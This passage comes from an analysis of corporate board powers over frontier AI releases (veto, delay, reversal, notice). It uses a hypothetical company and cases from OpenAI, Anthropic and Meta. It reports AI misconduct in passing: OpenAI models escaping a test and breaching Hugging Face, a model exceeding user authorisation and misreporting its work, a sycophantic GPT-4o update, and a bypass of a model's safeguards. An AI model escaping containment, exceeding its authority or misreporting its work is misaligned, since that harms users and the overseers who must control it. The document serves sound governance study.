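Under a veto, lateness also works against the directors, because the launch goes ahead unless they vote in time. Larkmoor's committee receives the evidence package on the 10th for a launch on the 20th. If the bylaws require three days' notice of a meeting, a member who wants a vote on the 19th must call the meeting by the 16th. An extra test takes a week, so it must start by the 12th to produce a result by the 19th, and a member who requests it that day must call the meeting before knowing the result. If the test starts on the 14th, the result arrives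 on the 21st, a day after the veto expires. Under an approval right, the same late test would delay the launch by a day and cost Larkmoor $10 million.

A veto is therefore of little use unless management must send the complete package and then wait a fixed time before launching. Without that waiting period, Larkmoor's chief executive could deliver the package on the 10th and launch on the 11th.

The drafter should also define which versions of the model a veto covers. If it covers only the version in the package, the engineers could train the model for one more day and propose the result as something new. Larkmoor's veto should extend to later versions from the same training run until the committee lifts it.

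A veto may save directors less time than they expect, because committee members still have to read about every release to know which one to stop. With twenty releases a year and ten hours of reading for each, that takes each member 200 hours. A single three-hour meeting to object to a release brings the total to 203 hours, compared with 260 hours if the committee meets to vote on every release. Requiring approval for only the six riskiest releases would take 78 hours.

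A veto is also socially harder to use. A doubtful director can withhold a yes vote fairly quietly, but using a veto means calling a meeting to overrule a chief executive who has already announced a date. But a veto right doesn't delay a harmless update when directors are unavailable to vote. That makes it a reasonable choice for the fourteen minor releases that Larkmoor exempts from a vote, while the other six still require approval.

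### Three kinds of delay

A director with doubts about a release may want more time rather than a ban. A delay right can allow a delay for a fixed period, until stated conditions are met, or with no stated end.

A **fixed waiting period** delays a release for a set number of days and ends without anyone having to certify anything. The release then goes ahead unless the board uses another right. A company can apply the period automatically to every release of a given kind, or let the committee impose it case by case. The cost depends heavily on when the period starts. If Larkmoor counts a 14-day wait from the arrival of the package on the 10th, the launch moves from the 20th to the 24th, at a cost of $40 million. Counting from the planned launch on the 20th would raise the cost to $140 million.

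A fixed delay can run out before the directors have an answer, or before they can act on one. If the committee imposes a seven-day delay on the 19th and orders a test the same day, the result arrives on the 26th and the launch follows on the 27th, which leaves too little time to call another meeting. Even with more time, a committee that holds only a delay right couldn't block the release after a bad result, so a fixed delay works best alongside a veto. The drafter should also limit renewals, since a committee that can renew a seven-day delay without limit can stop a release for good. With one renewal allowed, Larkmoor's delay can't cost more than $140 million.

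A **delay until stated conditions are met** ends when someone certifies that the model has met them. Suppose Larkmoor's model goes beyond its user's instructions in 12 of 1,000 trial tasks, and on the 13th the committee delays the launch until the figure is 2 or fewer. The engineers need nine days to retrain the model and seven to retest it, so the earliest launch date is the 29th, nine days late, at a cost of $90 million. If the model fails the retest and they repeat the work, the launch is 25 days late and costs $250 million.

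The strength of this delay depends on who certifies. If the chief executive does, the person under pressure to stop a loss of $10 million a day also decides when the delay ends. If the committee certifies by vote, the model can't be released until the committee agrees, so the committee in effect holds an approval right over that model. If the head of testing certifies, the arrangement remains a true delay, because the launch can proceed on that person's signature with no further vote. The rule should name a substitute in case that post is vacant.

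It should also cover the case where a model never meets the conditions. Larkmoor could set a final date 60 days out. If the release then goes ahead anyway, management can wait out the conditions, which would delay the release by at most 60 days. Letting the proposal lapse on that date is safer when a condition concerns a severe risk, because management would have to start again with a new package.

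An **open-ended delay** has neither an end date nor a condition that anyone could check. A vague condition, such as "until the committee is satisfied", also produces one. The delay lasts until the board votes to end it, so it has the same effect as a veto. Directors may find "not yet" easier to say than "no", so they could be more willing to use the power. But in a dispute, management could argue that a power to "delay" implies an eventual release, so a drafter who wants the board to have a veto should use that word.

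| Kind of delay | Who certifies that it can end | What happens at expiry | Cost to Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, seven days | Nobody | Release goes ahead | $70 million |
| Until conditions are met | A named person, such as the head of testing | Release goes ahead once certified; at a final date it either goes ahead or lapses, as the rule provides | $90 million if the first repair works, $250 million if the second does |
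| Open-ended | Nobody; the board votes to lift it | It doesn't expire | $300 million for every 30 days |

Directors can weigh these costs against the harm they hope to prevent. OpenAI's threshold for a severe incident includes losses of more than $1 billion. A delay that costs $70 million is worth it financially if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by more than seven percentage points. Probably few releases carry that much avoidable risk. But this calculation leaves out deaths, and it counts all sales missed during the delay as lost, although some customers would buy later.

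### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

These rights can be hard to tell apart in practice, as the case of OpenAI's committee shows. Over eighteen months, its published powers grew from giving advice to delaying releases, and then to what OpenAI and a state attorney general called approval.

The board formed the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Its members included Altman and five of the company's technical and policy staff, one of them the chief scientist. Some of the people responsible for building and launching models therefore helped advise the board on them.

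After that review, in September, the company reorganised the committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would have, "along with the full board", the "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The committee would also approve a new framework defining a successful launch.

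The phrase "along with the full board" could mean that either body may delay a release or that they must act together. OpenAI (2025) dropped the phrase in a February update on its voluntary commitments and described the authority as the committee's own. Neither version specifies who decides when the concerns are resolved, which determines whether the committee can hold a model back indefinitely or management can end the delay when it wants.

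In October 2025 OpenAI moved its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, which its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained commitments about the committee. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, although the corporation is the body whose safety decisions it reviews.
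- The nonprofit and the corporation will sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. The chair may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about AI safety and security.
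- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model that has passed the company's tests. This power matters because a company's thresholds may miss a danger, and it lets the committee act on a risk that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't measure.

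Delaware's terms largely match California's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, finds the approval right and the power to halt releases in both documents. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the corporation's board within a year.

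These terms still don't settle what happens if the committee does nothing. Under an approval right the model would not be released, whereas under a power to halt releases it would be. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", but the practice OpenAI had published was a power to delay. The contract between the nonprofit and the corporation might resolve this, or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that first set out the committee's authority. OpenAI has published neither, so for now the effect of inaction should be recorded as "not stated". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI also hasn't explained which actions count as "relating to safety and security".

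#### "Authority to delay" and "request delays"

Kolter, the committee's chair, has described its power more modestly than OpenAI has. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, quotes him as saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". If management can refuse such a request, the committee has only a right to be heard. The written authority supports the view that the committee has a right to delay releases, and Kolter may have been describing how colleagues speak to each other. He also said that the October agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

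In the same interview, in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that many other times the committee had asked for more information or data before its "final review", and that the wait had delayed the model. He also testified that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority.

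So the committee had used its power at least twice by May 2026, and its questions had slowed other launches. Kolter's reference to a final review suggests that models normally wait for the committee to finish, which is closer to required approval than to a veto. His testimony is weaker evidence on whether management must obey. If executives agreed to every request, the committee has not had to enforce one. The quoted testimony also leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and who decided they were ready.

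#### The committee in 2026

The committee's newest known member is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board and to the committee, which Kolter still chairs. Christiano also attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government post, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The Foundation says the committee now governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", including the corporation.

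Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. California's wording is less clear, because it calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" means serving when the parties signed in October 2025, he doesn't count. But the requirement is more naturally read as ensuring that two directors have no seat on the corporation's board, and he has none.

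The committee had four members in November 2025, so it has five if nobody has left. Three of the five would also be directors of the corporation. If all five attend and a majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need the vote of at least one of those three to halt a release.

They also need to hear about problems in time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the corporation, and the committee's members work part-time. The report also examines the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public record doesn't show whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the breach, but this oversight began after the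 harm was done.

### Holds that management announced

Executives can also hold a model back without the board. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". A board with the right to delay a release can impose that requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, both announced holds in the autumn of 2026. The holds show that the companies were willing to delay, but the public accounts don't show that a board required them to.

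OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because the model went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

The CBS News account gives no release date for the model and no measurable condition for releasing it, so the hold is open-ended. The account also doesn't mention the board or the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could have requested the hold, agreed to it, or heard about it later. Kolter has treated the committee's proceedings as confidential, so the omission is only weak evidence that the committee played no part. But the account doesn't establish that a board stopped the release.

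Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company would extend the six-week training delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a six-week training delay pushed back a launch at Larkmoor by 42 days, it would cost $420 million.

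Anthropic itself decides whether it is "satisfied" with its progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects to this and adds that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. The point about verification is fair. But the commentary accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock offering documents on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

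The 14-day wait applies automatically, but only to some internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes it as a limit on using new models to improve future ones, meant to slow a cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Staff may still use a new model for alignment, security and safety research during the two weeks, according to Tech Trenches. The wait ends automatically, but someone has to decide which research is exempt. According to the Tech Trenches commentary, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could decide this but names nobody to check that the company keeps to the 14 days. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

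The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new frontier models. Tech Trenches describes the pause more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until the filters that detect misuse improve, and notes that Anthropic released two other models on 9 November. On that description, the pause lasts until Anthropic judges the filters good enough.

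None of these three accounts mentions a vote by Anthropic's board on any of the measures, and all attribute the decisions to Amodei or the company. The board may have discussed the measures in private. American securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign the registration statement for a stock offering, so most of Anthropic's directors had at least formal notice of the training delay by 26 October. Their signatures don't show that they ordered the delay, or that Amodei would need their consent to end it.

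## Reversing a release decision afterwards

A board that can only veto or delay a release can't act once the model is out, but a board with a reversal right can still withdraw it. Withdrawal takes away something customers may rely on, and it can't undo what people have already done with the model. Users lose nothing if the board reverses the decision before launch, because they never had the model.

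### Reversal before launch

Before launch, a reversal right works as a late veto, but directors may be unable to use it in time if it is worded as a right to "reverse a decision". They can veto a proposal, but arguably can't reverse a decision until somebody has made one. If Larkmoor's chief executive leaves the formal decision until the morning of the launch, the directors have only a few hours to overturn it. If the bylaws require three days' notice of a meeting, the directors can't act before launch.

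A drafter can close this gap by requiring the chief executive to record each release decision in writing, send it to the directors the same day, and wait at least five days before release. The rule should also treat a public announcement of a launch date as a decision, so that nobody can argue there is nothing to reverse yet.

### What withdrawal can undo

After launch, reversing a decision means withdrawing the model. How much that achieves depends on the kind of release.

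| Kind of release | What the developer can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Further use by staff | Code and research the model has already produced, possibly including work on its successor |
| Limited access | Further use by a known list of outsiders | Whatever they learned or built, though the developer can contact each of them |
| General access through a service | Further use through the website and the API | Answers that users have saved, and any harm already under way |
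| Publication of the weights | Downloads from the developer's own page | Every copy already downloaded, and any copies people make from those |

If a model has given someone instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, cutting off access prevents anyone else from getting them from the model, but the first person still has them. Withdrawal therefore works best against harms that depend on continued use, such as an AI agent repeatedly exceeding its instructions, and does little against harms that take only one answer. For published weights, a reversal right is nearly useless after the first day, so a board that wants control over publication needs to vote beforehand.

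The board could withdraw a release without switching the model off, by ordering a return to the previous version, limiting access to approved customers, removing a feature such as internet access, or requiring a stronger filter. A return to the previous version is possible only if the engineers have kept it ready to run. OpenAI's security controls for highly capable models include procedures for restoring its systems to an earlier state after a change. Larkmoor could similarly require its engineers to keep the last approved model available for 30 days after each launch.

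### Exposure before the order takes effect

Until a withdrawal takes effect, people keep using the model. One way to measure this exposure is in user-days, counting one person's use on one day as one:

exposure = users per day × (days from launch to warning + days from warning to decision + days from decision to shut-off)

Say Larkmoor's new model reaches 3 million users a day from the morning of the 20th. On the morning of the 22nd, a researcher shows the company that a simple trick defeats the model's safety filter. The committee needs three days' notice to meet, so it votes on the morning of the 25th. The engineers need another day to move customers back to the old model. Exposure is 3 million × (2 + 3 + 1), or 18 million user-days.

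The figure changes a great deal with who can give the order. The last row assumes a 30-day month.

| Who orders the withdrawal | Decision | Access ends | Exposure in user-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's chair alone, until the committee can meet | 22nd | 23rd | 9 million |
| The committee, at three days' notice | 25th | 26th | 18 million |
| The full board, which calls its own meeting after the committee has met | 28th | 29th | 27 million |
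| The committee, at its next regular meeting | 10th of the next month | 11th | 63 million |

If one user-day in a million gives someone dangerous instructions, there would be nine such cases before the chair's order and 18 before the committee's, and neither order would retrieve the instructions.

Better monitoring shortens only the first part of the delay. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it uses about 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI had not run this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Even if Larkmoor received its warning at the moment of launch, three days' notice and a day of engineering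 would still produce 12 million user-days of exposure.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the leading published example of a reversal right. The first version, from December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), made the chief executive or their designee the default decision-maker and allowed the board to overrule that person. In the April 2025 version, leadership still decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. Appendix B keeps the reversal right in nearly the same words: the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

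The right survived, but several provisions that would help directors use it did not.

| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designee | The same |
| Who picks the advisory group? | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership; the text mentions no consultation |
| Does the board get regular reports? | Yes, monthly, though leadership or the group's chair could change the frequency | Not stated |
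| Must directors ask for documents? | No, they receive appropriate documents automatically | The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports |
| Who reviews decisions? | The board | The committee |
| Who can reverse them? | The board | The board |
| By when? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does OpenAI practise for emergencies? | The advisory group calls for drills, at least yearly as a recommendation | OpenAI gives drills lower priority and relies on continuous adversarial testing |

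The 2023 rules also required the advisory group's chair to share each case with the board when sending it to leadership, so a director would have learned of a disputed launch without first suspecting one. Under the 2025 rules, the committee can demand the same papers, but it may not know when it needs to ask for them.

Under the 2025 wording, the committee also reviews a release decision but the board has the power to reverse it, so a withdrawal could require two meetings, as in the third row of the Larkmoor exposure table. OpenAI's later agreements with two state attorneys general partly solve this problem by letting the committee, which is now part of the nonprofit's board, halt a release itself. The April 2025 text predates those agreements and refers only to "the OpenAI Board of Directors", so it is somewhat unclear whether the nonprofit's directors or the corporation's now hold the reversal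 right.

The right is broad in two ways. The board can "mandate a revised course of action", so it could keep a model available while ordering a stronger filter or a smaller group of users. "A decision" also includes a refusal to launch, so the wording, read literally, lets the board order a release that the chief executive has declined to make. A drafter who wants a safety right that can only restrict releases should limit it to decisions that allow or widen a release.

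Both versions include a fast-track procedure for a severe risk that develops suddenly. OpenAI can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. Neither version gives the board a role in this procedure or a way to meet sooner, so the directors may learn of an emergency only after management has dealt with it.

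This weakness is serious because of the harms involved. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be immediate or practically impossible to remedy, among other criteria. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework therefore lets the board act after a release on risks that OpenAI chose to track partly because acting then may not help. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but not to suspend the model in the meantime.

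On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI described its risk determinations as subject to oversight by the Safety and Security Committee, a vaguer role than a power to reverse. The April 2025 text therefore appears to be the latest published version of the reversal right. Anyone relying on it should check whether the rewrite has changed Appendix B.

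### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to the company's account, published on 2 May, it released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

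The faulty update was fully available for about four days, in a service that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. The company made the decision, and its account mentions no board vote. Withdrawing the update caused users little disruption, since they went back to a model they had been using the week before. The greater harm was to people who had taken the flattery seriously, and the rollback couldn't reverse whatever they had done as a result.

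The episode supports the argument that launching a model can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched anyway. A board voting before the launch would probably have approved the update too, unless the evidence package had included the testers' doubts.

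It also shows that the scope of a reversal right matters. The reversal right in OpenAI's framework might not have covered the update, because the framework tracks three kinds of risk (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and excessive flattery isn't one of them. The board would still have had its general authority over the company.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

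Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June, restricted access to Fable 5 and to the more capable Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it covered internal use as well as public access.

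Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that can't tell its users apart may have to withdraw a model from all of them to block a few. A board that wants the option of a narrower withdrawal would have to make sure beforehand that the company can identify the customers who would keep access.

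Press accounts disagree on how long the suspension lasted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks in its headline, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes a freeze of roughly three. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had already returned to a group of government-approved organisations.

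Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models throughout the suspension, but Fable 5 was not quite the same when it returned. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported way around the model's safeguards in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stops some legitimate programming requests, which the service passes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, then had to buy credits. The Russian news site Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports that subscribers got about ten days of included access in total, three before the suspension and seven after it, instead of the two weeks Anthropic had promised.

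At Larkmoor, if a day of withdrawal costs as much as a day of delay, an 18-day suspension would cost $180 million. A real withdrawal could cost more, because customers who have built products on a model may leave for a competitor and not return.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason for the order. The government had not detailed its concern in writing, but Anthropic understood it to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, also reports Anthropic's broader objection that withdrawing models over such narrow problems "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

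A board considering a withdrawal should expect similar arguments from its own management, and they may be right. If a rival's model gives the same help, withdrawing one model reduces the danger only a little, and if every discovered bypass led to a withdrawal, no model would stay available for long. But directors can't easily judge these claims quickly, so it helps to agree before launch on what evidence would justify a suspension. Larkmoor's rule could, for example, require suspension when two testers independently get past the filter on a set of dangerous requests more than 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic has since proposed a shared industry scale for rating how serious a bypass is, which might eventually serve the same purpose.

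The Fable 5 case is good evidence that a company can cut off a widely used model on short notice and later restore it. It provides little evidence about whether directors would order a withdrawal themselves, because neither Anthropic's board nor its management started this one.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has accepted binding reversals of its content moderation decisions for years. Its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, reviews decisions to remove or leave up posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The members are not Meta's corporate directors and have no authority over the release of its AI models.

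Users can appeal to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases to it. Under the charter, Meta must carry out a decision on a post unless doing so could break the law, and the bylaws give it seven days. Meta must respond to the Oversight Board's wider policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. In its first set of five decisions, in January 2021, the Oversight Board overturned Meta four times. In one of those four cases, Meta had already restored the post, which was about breast cancer symptoms, after the Oversight Board chose the case, so the prospect of review had some effect before the ruling.

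The comparison supports making reversal orders for AI releases binding and giving management a deadline to carry them out. OpenAI's framework has no such deadline. But the Oversight Board's standard timetable allows about 90 days for a decision, which is far too long for a dangerous model. At 3 million users a day, Larkmoor would accumulate 270 million user-days in that time. The Oversight Board's expedited procedure can produce a decision in as little as 48 hours.

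When the Oversight Board restores or removes a post, few people other than its author and readers notice, but withdrawing a model can interrupt the work of thousands of companies at once. Directors will therefore probably hesitate much longer before withdrawing one.

### When reversal is enough

The case for a reversal right is that directors can act on how people use a model as well as on test results, and that harmless releases don't have to wait for a vote.

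The second advantage is easier to price. Suppose Larkmoor's six annual approval votes each delay a launch by one day on average. Replacing them with a reversal right would save $60 million a year. Repairing a faulty model takes the same time whether the board finds the fault before or after launch, so the company pays for that either way. The $60 million therefore buys only the chance to find a fault before anyone is exposed. If the votes would catch one faulty model a year that the committee would otherwise not withdraw until the 26th, they would prevent 18 million user-days of exposure. They would be worth their cost if the harm averaged more than about $3.30 per user-day.

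The average harm from a chatbot that flatters people may well fall below that figure. An average is the wrong guide for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because one user can cause most of the damage on the first day. Larkmoor could reasonably rely on reversal for the fourteen minor releases it exempts from a vote, and keep requiring approval for the other six and for any publication of weights.

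Directors may also find it harder to order a withdrawal than to refuse a release. A refusal costs the company future sales, while a withdrawal draws complaints from existing customers and forces the directors to admit that the company released something it shouldn't have. Letting the committee's chair suspend a model for five days makes the first step easier, because the chair needs only to find the warning serious enough to investigate. The rule should also specify who can restore the model. Otherwise, the chief executive might end the suspension the next morning by switching the model back on as a "new" release.

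## Being told without a power to stop

Directors can't reverse a release they don't know about. A notification right solves only that problem, but directors can use the information and some time it provides to exercise the powers that company law gives every board.

### What directors can do with a warning

Larkmoor's full board can vote to take a launch decision back from the chief executive, and it can replace the chief executive. A single director has less power but can ask questions, press for another test or lobby the other six. A chief executive who expects seven people to read the test results may also fix a problem before sending the results out.

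Delaware law separately lets directors inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role. But they have to ask, and they are unlikely to ask for a model's test results if they don't know it is about to launch.

Suppose Larkmoor's only rule on releases is that every director must receive the evidence package ten days before launch. The package arrives on the 10th for a launch on the 20th. The timetable is the same as for a veto. If a director asks for the week-long test by the 12th and calls a board meeting by the 16th, the board can have the result when it meets on the 19th and can vote to stop the launch.

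Ten days' notice therefore works as a weak veto. The safety committee has no power of its own over releases under this rule, so two worried members can't stop the launch by outvoting the third. They would need two more votes at a board meeting if all seven directors attend. The chief executive could also refuse the test. And if the bylaws let only the chief executive call a meeting, the directors might not get one in time.

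With less notice, even these options disappear.

| Package arrives | Extra test before launch | Board meeting before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Possible if a director asks by the 12th | Possible, with the test result |
| 15th | Too late; the result would come on the 22nd | Possible if someone calls it by the 16th |
| 17th | Too late | Too late; the earliest meeting is on the 20th |
| 20th, launch day | Too late | Too late; the earliest meeting is on the 23rd |

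If the directors hear about the release on launch day and vote on the 23rd to withdraw the model, the engineers need until the 24th to shut it off. At 3 million users a day, that makes 12 million user-days of exposure. The directors could meet sooner if all seven waived the notice period, but any director who favoured the launch could refuse.

### Drafting the notice

A clause such as "management shall keep the board informed of releases" leaves the details of notice open. The drafter should first decide whether the board is told before or after management makes its decision. A director's question can easily change the plan before the decision, but afterwards the chief executive will be defending a choice already made and may have promised customers a date.

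The drafter can set the number of days before launch by adding up the time needed to read the package, run the longest test a director is likely to want, and give notice of a meeting. As with a veto, the rule should forbid launch until that period has passed. Otherwise, if management sends the package late, the directors can only complain after the launch.

Directors also need more than a summary, because whoever writes it decides which findings matter. But raw results alone would be too much for them to absorb. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, summarises its findings in about four pages and spends about sixty on a single threat, models acting on goals their developers didn't intend. A part-time director will probably read the four pages closely and only parts of the sixty. Larkmoor's rule should provide both a summary and a detailed analysis, with the underlying results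 available on request.

A director who finds something odd should be able to call the head of testing without asking the chief executive first. Anthropic has given outsiders similar access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools in October 2026. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Larkmoor's directors need a named contact who may speak freely, though they don't need office space.

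The last choice is whether anyone must report disagreement. If the testers split three to two on whether a model is safe, a summary may say only that "the team recommends launch". Larkmoor's package must already include the testers' own objections. If there are none, the head of testing should sign a statement saying so, so that directors can tell agreement from an omission.

Consultation also needs deadlines for both sides. Larkmoor could give the committee until the 15th to reply to a package sent on the 10th. The chief executive would then have to answer in writing by the 16th, with reasons for rejecting any advice. That would leave just enough time to call a board meeting for the 19th. Without a deadline for the answer, the chief executive could reply as the launch begins.

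### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the clearest published example of a policy that requires management to inform the board but not to obey it. It also requires board approval for a few matters, but not for ordinary launches.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Staff wrote a Capability Report on whether a model was close to a danger threshold. If the model needed stronger protections, they also wrote a Safeguards Report on whether those were adequate. If the two officers then chose to deploy, they had to share their decision, the relevant report and any feedback "before moving forward" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors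 to Anthropic's board.

Notice came after the decision but before the release. The policy set no minimum notice period, so an email an hour before launch would have satisfied its wording. The notice requirement also didn't cover every release. A model needed a full assessment, and so a Capability Report, only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, if six months of improvements had built up, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for one.

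Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, stopped tying the board's notice to a model's launch. It replaced the two reports with a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of the company's public models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any deployment plans that follow from it. They then "promptly" share their decisions, the report and internal feedback with the board and the trust. The 2025 policy also required them to share external feedback, but the 2026 wording omits that requirement.

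Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this procedure. The board's part depends on the matter.

| Matter under version 3.4 | Who decides | The board | The trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report and the deployment plans that follow | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Told promptly afterwards | Told promptly afterwards |
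| A Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board and the trust must both approve | Approves | Approves |
| A change to the policy | The two officers propose, the board approves | Approves | Consulted |
| Choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Consulted | Approves |
| Reports that staff have broken the policy | Management investigates | Told quarterly, and promptly if a confirmed breach poses a material safety risk | Not stated |
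| Launch of a model between Risk Reports | Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments | Not stated | Not stated, though it receives regular briefings |

The last row matters most for a release. Suppose Anthropic approves a Risk Report on 1 March and launches a new model on 2 March. The directors may not receive the next report until about 1 September, six months after the launch. If the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks at launch. But the policy doesn't require anyone to send that analysis to the directors first, so they could receive it no earlier than the public.

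Anthropic's directors probably hear about major launches earlier than that, since Amodei, the chief executive, is one of them. Risk Reports may also give directors a fuller view than the old reports did, because they discuss how the models' risks and protections fit together. But a report that arrives months after a launch doesn't help a director stop it. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy has also required regular briefings for the trust since April 2026. It doesn't require them for the board.

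#### Where the board must approve

A company makes a "marginal risk" argument when it claims that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already create the same danger. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Their approval applies to the report rather than to a single launch.

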